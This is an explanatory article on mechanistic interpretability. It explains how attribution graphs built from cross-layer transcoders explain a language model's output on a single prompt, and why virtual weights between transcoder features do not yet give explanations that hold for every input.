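# From single-prompt attribution graphs to global circuits read from a model's weights

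## Transformers, features and the scope of an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, step by step. Researchers study both the network's activations and its weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they vary with the input. Weights are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, and they stay the same for every input. By tracing activations, a researcher can explain why a language model gave a particular answer to a particular question. An explanation derived from the weights ought to cover the model's answers in general. How to get from explanations of single answers to general ones is one of the field's central open problems.

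### The ambition to read a network as a program

The idea of reading weights directly goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they labelled speculative: networks consist of features, weights connect the features into circuits, and similar features and circuits recur across models. Their best-known example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves of a given orientation. The weights into these neurons from simpler curve detectors were strongly positive along the shape of the curve, so a simpler detector firing anywhere on the curve excites the later neuron. The team used this pattern to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one. They wrote that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights".

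Within a year, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compared neural networks to software. It likened weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program and neurons to its registers or variables, which the analyst has to name. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to transformers, the architecture of modern language models. The hope was to recover something like source code from a model's weights, but the paper studied only models with at most two layers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes reading a network like a program as the field's ambitious hope. It calls weights the network's "most natural global components" because a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two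 appear.

Even for the curve detectors, the 2020 team conceded that some other, rare stimulus might also activate the neurons, and they could not explain many of the smaller weights. Studying a neuron's behavior on some inputs does not establish everything it does.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, a transformer maintains a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far is called the residual stream, and it lets a late layer use what a much earlier one contributed. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in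 the vocabulary.

A transformer block adds to the stream *x* twice, first from its attention heads and then from an MLP layer:

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then computes scores by taking the dot product of each token's query with the keys of other tokens and its own, though a language model uses only the token itself and earlier tokens. Softmax exponentiates the scores for each query and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern, which varies with the text even though the matrices are fixed. The head uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream of the token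 that supplied the query. The output at token *i* is W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, where A is the attention pattern. The queries and keys determine where a head copies from (its QK circuit), and the value and output matrices determine what it copies (its OV circuit).

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. One matrix computes a value for each of the layer's neurons, which are typically four times as numerous as the stream's dimensions. A non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then acts on each value, and a second matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. Most models also normalise the vector before each layer, rescaling it by its own size.

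### Features, superposition and transcoders

Neurons are the obvious units for a readable description, and they worked well for curves in InceptionV1. But the same model has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this, called polysemantic, quickly make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. In large language models, neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare.

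Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are directions or learned units in a model's activations that respond to an interpretable property of the input, such as a word being a Polish surname. A direction is a fixed combination of the activation vector's entries. The more active a feature is, the further the vector extends in the feature's direction, and when several features are active, their contributions add up. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weighed three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early.

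"Toy Models of Superposition" showed why neurons and features don't match one to one. A space with many dimensions has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In one experiment, a small network had to compress five features into two numbers. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored additional features in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, in which an active feature makes those that overlap with it look slightly active too. Rare features interfere less because overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a ReLU can cut small spurious activations to zero.

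A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling features out of superposition. It is a separate network that researchers train to reproduce a model's activations from a much longer list of units, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the units at zero on any one token. A transcoder has the same shape and a different target: it receives the input of an MLP layer and must imitate the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

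z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec z + b_dec

where *z* holds the activations of the features. Each feature thus has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The advantage over a sparse autoencoder lies in what happens between layers. Autoencoder features before and after an MLP still have the whole tangle of neurons between them, whereas a transcoder takes the tangle's place. Legibility does not seem to suffer. When the authors examined 50 features of each kind from one model without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

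Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with the cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to the outputs of their own MLP layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the model's MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model had ten million features, and it matched the original's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. Even when the outputs match, the replacement can reach them by different steps. Researchers therefore have to test separately for mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a description works by the same steps as the model.

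### Four scopes of a claim

For simplicity, suppose feature A is either off (0) or on (1). Someone reports that A raises feature B by 2, meaning that B's activation is 2 higher than it would be with A switched off and everything else left alone. The report can still mean four different things, and different evidence would refute each one.

| Scope | What "A raises B by 2" asserts | What refutes it |
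|---|---|---|
| On this prompt | On one given text, switching A off lowers B by 2 | Switching A off on that text and finding some other change |
| For every prompt in a narrow domain | The same holds for each prompt in a stated set where A is on | One prompt in the set with a different change |
| On average over a data distribution | Over texts from a stated source where A is on, the mean change is 2 | A mean clearly different from 2 in a large sample; one odd prompt is not enough |
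| On any input at all | The same holds for every possible string of tokens where A is on, nonsense and deliberate attacks included | One input of any sort with a different change |

A claim about one prompt is the easiest to test, but it supports few conclusions about other prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment on one input which shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. On another input, English surnames might activate the later feature. On a third, the Polish feature might be active while the later one is not.

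If a domain is small enough, researchers can check all of it. Ameisen and colleagues ran a model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Larger domains have to be sampled, and the sample may miss exceptions or the average may obscure them. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) retested three published circuits, meaning subsets of a model's components that supposedly perform a task. One of them completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, by supplying the recipient's name. The test replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with activity from another prompt, and measured how far the circuit's predictions diverged from the full model's. Across a million pairs of prompts, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 at worst. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, both ordinary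 subjects. The test was harsher than earlier ones because it combined prompts more freely. A circuit for picking a later year did better, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

They also calculated that 31,236 independent random samples are enough to bound the divergence in all but the worst thousandth of cases, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Random sampling cannot bound the worst case itself, so it cannot support a claim about "every prompt".

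Averages have a different weakness because they can merge two mechanisms into one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from the mixture. On a scale where 1 means that a circuit matches the full model and 0 that it does no better than an empty circuit, the mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It was not apparent from these good scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 55 per cent appeared in the box circuit but not the addition circuit, and 15 per cent appeared in the addition circuit but not the box circuit.

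An explanation also may not hold for every variant of a task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive wording. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other. The 7 pairs with no transfer are stronger evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task.

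An input-independent claim is meant to hold for every possible input, and there are too many inputs to test one by one. The one-layer model that Turner and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads up to 1,024 at a time, which allows about 10^3,699 different full-length inputs. An input-independent claim therefore needs an argument from how the network is built.

### Why a fixed weight is not yet a fixed effect

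Weights seem to supply that argument. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one, at the same token, is the source feature's activation, which depends on the input, multiplied by the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, which does not. This dot product is a virtual weight, the strength of the connection from one unit's output to another's input through the residual stream. If the virtual weight from A to B is 2, A's direct contribution to B is twice A's activation, so it still varies with the input.

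That does not follow, because the weight means only that A, when on, adds 2 to the sum from which B computes its activation (ignoring normalisation for now). When A is off, it adds nothing, so two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them that has no effect. Real features also vary in strength, so A at a strength of 0.3 would add 0.6.

B must also pass its threshold. Many transcoders use an activation function that outputs zero below a threshold and the full sum above it. Suppose B's threshold is 5 and A adds 2 to the sum. If B's other inputs come to 4, A lifts the sum to 6 and B's output rises from 0 to 6. If the other inputs come to 1, B outputs 0 with or without A. A raises B's output by exactly 2 only when the other inputs already exceed 5.

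Turner and colleagues found a case of this in their one-layer model, in a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. Attention to code tokens such as "public" raises the feature, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on them. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position also affects it through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. An analyst who read only the largest positive weights would therefore wrongly conclude that position drives the feature.

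Normalisation changes the size of every contribution. If other features double the factor by which the model divides the stream, A's contribution of 2 shrinks to 1. When A is on an earlier token than B, an attention head also scales A's contribution by its attention weight, which might be 0.9 in one text and 0.01 in another. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a strong match elsewhere in the text reduces A's share even if A is unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues therefore split the interaction between features into a context-independent part and a context-dependent part, and their basic global weights cover only the context-independent part.

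A weight near zero can also be misleading. Voss and colleagues multiplied out the weights across two layers of InceptionV1 to see what drives its boundary detectors, neurons that respond where fine texture meets smooth. Neurons two layers back that detect fine texture excite the boundary detectors in some contexts and inhibit them in others. These effects cancel in the product, so the texture neurons appeared to have no influence.

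On a single prompt, all these varying quantities have definite values, so an attribution graph can show which features were active and how much each contributed to the next. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that their group turned to such graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, which are useless virtual weights that exist only because features share dimensions. They add that the field's most ambitious vision still requires global analysis.

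## What the attribution graph of one prompt shows

Researchers also study single prompts with activation patching, a simpler experiment that intervenes in the model itself but shows only that certain activations mattered. An attribution graph gives a strength for every connection, but it describes a substitute for the model, so researchers have to check it against the original.

### Patching activations from one prompt into another

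In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another and observes how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and replaces, for example, one MLP layer's output with the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating the experiment for every layer and token shows where the information matters.

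The prompt whose answer the researcher wants to recover is the clean prompt, and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, measures how much of the clean behaviour a patch restores:

restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here Δ measures how strongly the model favours the clean prompt's answer. Suppose Δ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and equals 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If copying one layer's output from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run raises Δ to 2, the patch restores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75 per cent, of the difference between the two runs.

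Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a component needs input from both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. If either input is enough, the results are reversed. Real models have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70 per cent of a disabled component's effect.

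Patching one pair of prompts therefore shows only how the model handles the difference between them. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that handle the two names. It misses any that prepare the model to answer with a country, since both prompts need those. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results don't show how the model behaves outside the prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that different ways of corrupting a prompt and scoring the output could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

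Patching also doesn't show how an important activation arose or what later layers did with it. A variant called path patching restricts the change to a single connection, so it tests connections one at a time. An attribution graph covers all the direct connections between active features at once.

### A substitute that matches on one prompt

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues start from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features at layer ℓ read the residual stream x_ℓ. The CLT then estimates the output of that layer's MLP, y_ℓ, from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

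a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

JumpReLU is the threshold function described earlier. Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the squared error between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, added up over layers. The other is a sparsity penalty, added up over all features:

λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

Here a_i is a feature's activation, d_i is all its decoder vectors joined into one, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off near 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features. In the largest CLT for the team's 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the ten million features were active on each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent.

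If the CLT replaces every MLP, these errors accumulate, because earlier errors have already altered each layer's input. The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt. This model replaces the MLPs with the CLT's features, but keeps the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. It also adds an error term, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, at every layer and token to correct the CLT's errors.

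With these corrections, all the activations and output logits match the original model's exactly. This match is not evidence that the CLT is good, because the error terms would make even an untrained CLT match. The construction is meant to make the model easy to analyse. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones.

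### The graph for an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot simply have memorised its acronym. The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token, the error terms, and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the strength

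edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

In this formula, a_s is the source's activation, d_{s,ℓ} is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The matrix J_ℓ gives the combined effect on a vector of every linear path from the source's token and layer to the target's. A path along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, apart from normalisation. A path through an attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the head's attention weight on this prompt. When each transcoder serves a single layer, a feature has only one decoder vector and the sum over layers disappears. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this simpler version to a model that reads images as well as text.

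As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature on the token "Digital" has an activation of 4, and a head at the final token attends to "Digital" with a weight of 0.5. Suppose also that the feature's decoder vector, after passing through the head's OV matrix, has a dot product of 0.6 with the encoder vector of a second feature, which promotes a "D". Along this path, the first feature contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the second feature's input. The second feature activates if the sum of all such contributions exceeds its threshold.

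In the acronym graph, the main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed features that promote its first letter in the right place, and these feed a group of features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym, or that the acronym already has its N. The word "National" has very little influence. The team suspects that it mostly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph does not explain.

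The simplified graph depends partly on the analysts' judgment. Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings and contexts. The analysts grouped them into one "supernode" because all that matters here is that the word starts with a D. They grouped features by hand after finding that automated methods could not produce all the groupings they needed.

### Cutting the graph down

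Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. To find the important ones, the team first replaces each edge with its absolute value and rescales the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, then

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. Suppose a "Digital" feature supplies half of what enters a "say DAG" feature, which in turn supplies 40 per cent of what enters the output. That path is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the "Digital" feature also supplies 10 per cent of the output's input directly, its influence on the output is 0.3.

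The algorithm ranks nodes by this influence and by default keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of it. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The team acknowledges that the thresholds are arbitrary. On another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes, and raising the node threshold to 95 per cent left 236. Because the algorithm takes absolute values, the ranking also doesn't distinguish features that suppress the output from features that promote it.

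Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained error. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that reaches the output from the prompt, not from an error term. A path with an unexplained input halfway along can still raise the completeness score. In some graphs, error terms make up so much of the graph that almost nothing can be traced. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the team could not trace why the model refused.

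### What belongs to this prompt alone

The graph mixes fixed quantities with ones that hold for a single text.

| Part of the graph | On a different prompt |
|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder vectors, thresholds, OV matrices | The same |
| Which features are active, and how strongly | Different |
| Attention weights and normalisation factors | Different |
| Error terms | Different, again with no explanation of their origin |
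| Nodes and edges that survive pruning | Different, because the ranking depends on the output |
| Supernodes | The analyst has to group the features again |

An attribution graph omits features that were inactive on the prompt, even if their inactivity was important. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at several laboratories, who reproduced and extended the method, describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but it does not directly show how the model stores facts.

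Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows that the features in one prompt's graph can matter only for a narrow range of similar prompts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and made a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should supply a later year. The team then tested the most influential features on about a hundred versions of the sentence with other years. One feature affected the prediction only when the first year ended in 11, and another only for years from 06 to 14. An earlier study of the same task had combined many prompts and found neurons that favoured later years much more generally. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal more narrow features, each covering its own range. If so, the graph for 1711 contains only part of the mechanism, and a reader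 could not tell this from the graph alone.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve near a chosen point with a simpler function. For example, the straight line 9 + 6(x − 3) approximates x² near x = 3. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve gives 9.61, but at x = 5 the line gives 21 and the curve gives 25. Likewise, the local model is exact on its own prompt and becomes less reliable as the activations move away from their values on that prompt.

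Unlike a Taylor approximation, the local model may have the wrong slope. A Taylor approximation works well nearby because it has both the right value and the right slope. The error terms give the local model the right value, but they are constants, so they don't correct its slope. If a researcher changes an activation slightly, the CLT may respond differently from the MLPs it replaces. Only experiments can show how large the difference is.

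### Tests against the original model

The broadest test uses the CLT without error terms and does not freeze attention or normalisation. This full replacement model matched the 18-layer model's most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. The team drew the prompts at random from the Pile, an open collection of text, excluding books, and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The match rate depends heavily on which prompts and tokens are tested. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from its own tasks.

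A second test concerns the graphs themselves. On 20 prompts, the team switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. It compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

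This is good evidence that graphs pick out the right features, but it has limits. The team kept attention patterns fixed during its interventions, so the test could not detect effects through attention. A rank correlation is also a poor test of whether the effect sizes are right. Part of the agreement is automatic, because the edge and the intervention use the same vectors. When attention is fixed, suppressing feature A must therefore reduce a feature B that reads directly from it. As Ameisen and colleagues explain, the informative test is whether the change in B then affects a later feature C and the output as the graph predicts.

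The acronym graph did reasonably well by this standard. When the team set the features in either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode to the negative of their original values, the later features that promote "DA" weakened. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change a model's output meaningfully, and one of the acronym's supernodes had little effect until the team multiplied its activation by −5. The team takes the need for such large interventions as a sign that its features capture the mechanisms incompletely.

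The third test compares the local replacement model with the original more broadly. The team made the same change to both, such as altering an early feature, and compared the resulting shifts in later layers. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity of the shifts was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain. The sizes of the shifts were much less accurate than their directions, and larger CLTs did worse on size. The team suspects that the cause is the replacement model's fixed normalisation factors, which in the original model would adjust to the change.

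*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses attribution graphs to study five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" because "accountant" should follow, so the model needs to represent "accountant" before it writes the article. The largest model usually got such cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In a typical graph for the largest model, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "a" or "an", and these promoted "an".

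The researchers tested this hypothesis across the whole dataset. They searched automatically for features that represented the planned word and switched them off wherever a model had succeeded. Performance fell on the "an" sentences and hardly changed on the "a" sentences. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the same features by five, which greatly improved its performance on "an". The effects were much weaker when they held all other features fixed, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. This supports the intermediate step shown in the graph. The difference between "a" and "an" is as important, because no single graph for an "an" sentence could have revealed it. The models seem to need the plan mainly when it overrides the more common word.

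### The right output by different steps

Such interventions can confirm a step that appears in the graph, but they are less suited to finding steps that the CLT has left out. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". When they gave each layer its own transcoder, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced the whole path to features in the first layer.

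This compression is useful because a model may strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and a reader hardly needs to see each repetition. But in the per-layer graph, some Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then kept reinforcing each other. The CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT produces the right answer but misrepresents how the model produces it.

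Nobody knows the true mechanism in that example, so researchers have turned to small networks whose mechanism they do know. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained to imitate this network normally learns the two ReLU terms for each input. Olah then repeated one input vector, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], so that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that responded to p as a whole and produced p as its output. The original network has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active on p instead of three.

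The two mechanisms give the same outputs on p but respond differently when an input changes. If the first input drops from 1 to 0.8, only the first output of the original network changes, while the transcoder's special feature weakens and changes all three outputs. This difference shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output of a layer changes for a small change in each input. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's, and the special feature disappeared.

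Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not expect the remedy to carry over perfectly. In a network with superposition, a feature shares its neurons with other features, whose traces in the Jacobian are not worth copying. Olah also points out that a transcoder has to reproduce the real network's state after every layer, which limits how wrong it can be. Similarly, two sorting programs that produce the same memory contents after every operation are probably the same program.

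A CLT weakens that safeguard because features from an early layer can supply the output of a much later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an argument first made in February 2026, shows this with a hand-built network. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and determines whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer checks each pair separately, and its second layer combines the results. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table of input combinations and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, though, removing the second layer's only neuron destroys the answer.

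The paper attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of a feature's joined decoder vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Its joined vector has length √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, using it to write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating separate features there.

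There are signs of the same tendency in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. The two methods also produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence, which it has memorised. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features changed "sell" to "selling", and they also worked in an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. This evidence is weaker than that from the hand-built network, because the true mechanism is unknown and the error could be in the per-layer transcoders.

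Some critics object that a single layer could compute the hand-built network's function, so it shouldn't matter that the CLT does it in one step. The authors answer that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the original network solves the task, and the original uses two steps. Another critic cares about a wrong mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than true and false. The authors agree that this test would be useful but hold that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two programs can multiply any numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

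The critic's standard may be enough for predicting a model's behaviour, but it is not enough for finding out whether the model performs an intermediate step. The proposed remedy is to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, but it may not work. A researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

### Whose weights are they?

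The fixed parts of an attribution graph are the encoder and decoder vectors and the virtual weights that researchers calculate from them. These describe the transcoder, which substitutes for part of the model. They also describe the model, and can support general claims about it, only if the transcoder's features correspond to something in it.

Two transcoders trained on the same MLP can learn different features, and so give different virtual weights, even though the model's own weights are identical. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that some features closely copy a single neuron of the original MLP, in both what they read and what they write. These neuron features account for a large share of the activity in late layers. They match the MLP's Jacobian well and tend to reappear when the transcoder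 is retrained from a different random start. Other features do neither reliably. In one comparison, a transcoder with about 32,000 features shared 9,800 with a second one trained from another start, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match.

The unstable features can still be useful. Many respond to recognisable concepts, and transcoders are much better than neurons at isolating specific two-word phrases. But knowing what a feature responds to doesn't show that the model computes with it. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from each layer's most active neurons with a small learned correction. It stayed closer to the original model's predictions than the transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Evidently, some of what transcoders learn to reproduce makes little difference to the model's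 behaviour.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) used an editing method called MEMIT to change a fact stored in a model's weights, but kept using the CLT trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, including paraphrases, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3. The more lenient completeness score fell by only about 0.06, because the error terms absorbed much of what the features no longer captured. Scores on prompts about related facts hardly changed. The edit left every virtual weight between the CLT's features unchanged, so an analyst who read only those weights would have missed it.

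## Weights between features that are the same on every input

Researchers can calculate the virtual weight between any two features without running the model, whether or not both features were active on a particular prompt.

### How the weight follows from the transcoder

The derivation comes from Dunefsky and colleagues. For autoencoder features on either side of an MLP, a standard measure of the earlier feature's contribution to the later one is z · ∂z′/∂z, the earlier feature's activation z multiplied by the rate at which the later feature's activation z′ changes with it. This rate depends on the state of the MLP's neurons, so both factors change with the input and neither supports a claim about all inputs.

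With transcoders, take a target feature t whose layer receives the vector x from the residual stream. Its activation is

a_t = ReLU(e_t · x + b_t)

where e_t is its encoder vector and b_t a constant. As long as the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing, so only e_t · x matters. The vector x is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so e_t · x splits into one term for each of them. In the term for an earlier MLP, the transcoder's output can stand in for the MLP's. Apart from a constant, that output is the sum of the decoder vectors d_s, each multiplied by its feature's activation a_s. The term becomes

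e_t · Σ_s a_s d_s = Σ_s a_s (d_s · e_t)

Source feature s contributes a_s × (d_s · e_t) to target feature t, where a_s is the source feature's activation on the given input and d_s · e_t is a virtual weight that stays the same on every input.

This example uses invented numbers and a residual stream of only two dimensions. Feature B has the encoder vector (0.5, 1), and three earlier features write to the stream.

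| Source | Decoder vector | Weight into B | Input 1: activation → contribution | Input 2: activation → contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 3 → 6 | 0.5 → 1 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 2 → −1 | 4 → −2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Sum | | | 5 | −1 |

If B has no constant and no other inputs, its activation is 5 on the first input and 0 on the second, even though the weights are the same both times. D has no direct effect on B, however active D is, because D's decoder vector is perpendicular to B's encoder vector.

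The derivation assumes that the target is active and that the transcoder imitates the MLP well. It also leaves out normalisation, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a constant estimated from the activations. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same formula to vision models. Its transcoders keep only the k most active features on each input, so the formula also requires that the target be one of those k features. A feature can receive the same total input from two images but be active on only one of them, because k other features are stronger on the other.

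For the neuron features that Shabalin and Piotrowski found, the weights also describe the original model fairly directly. When two features are very close copies of neurons, the virtual weight between them approximates a connection between the neurons themselves.

The same calculation works for the network's inputs and outputs. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with a token's embedding measures how much that token would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these values for the whole vocabulary a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. Similarly, multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding shows which output tokens the feature directly promotes.

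### Identifying a feature without seeing its text

Dunefsky and colleagues ran blind case studies to find out how useful such information is. They picked features at random from the transcoder for the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one responded to. They could use activations, attributions and any fixed weights, but could not look at the text.

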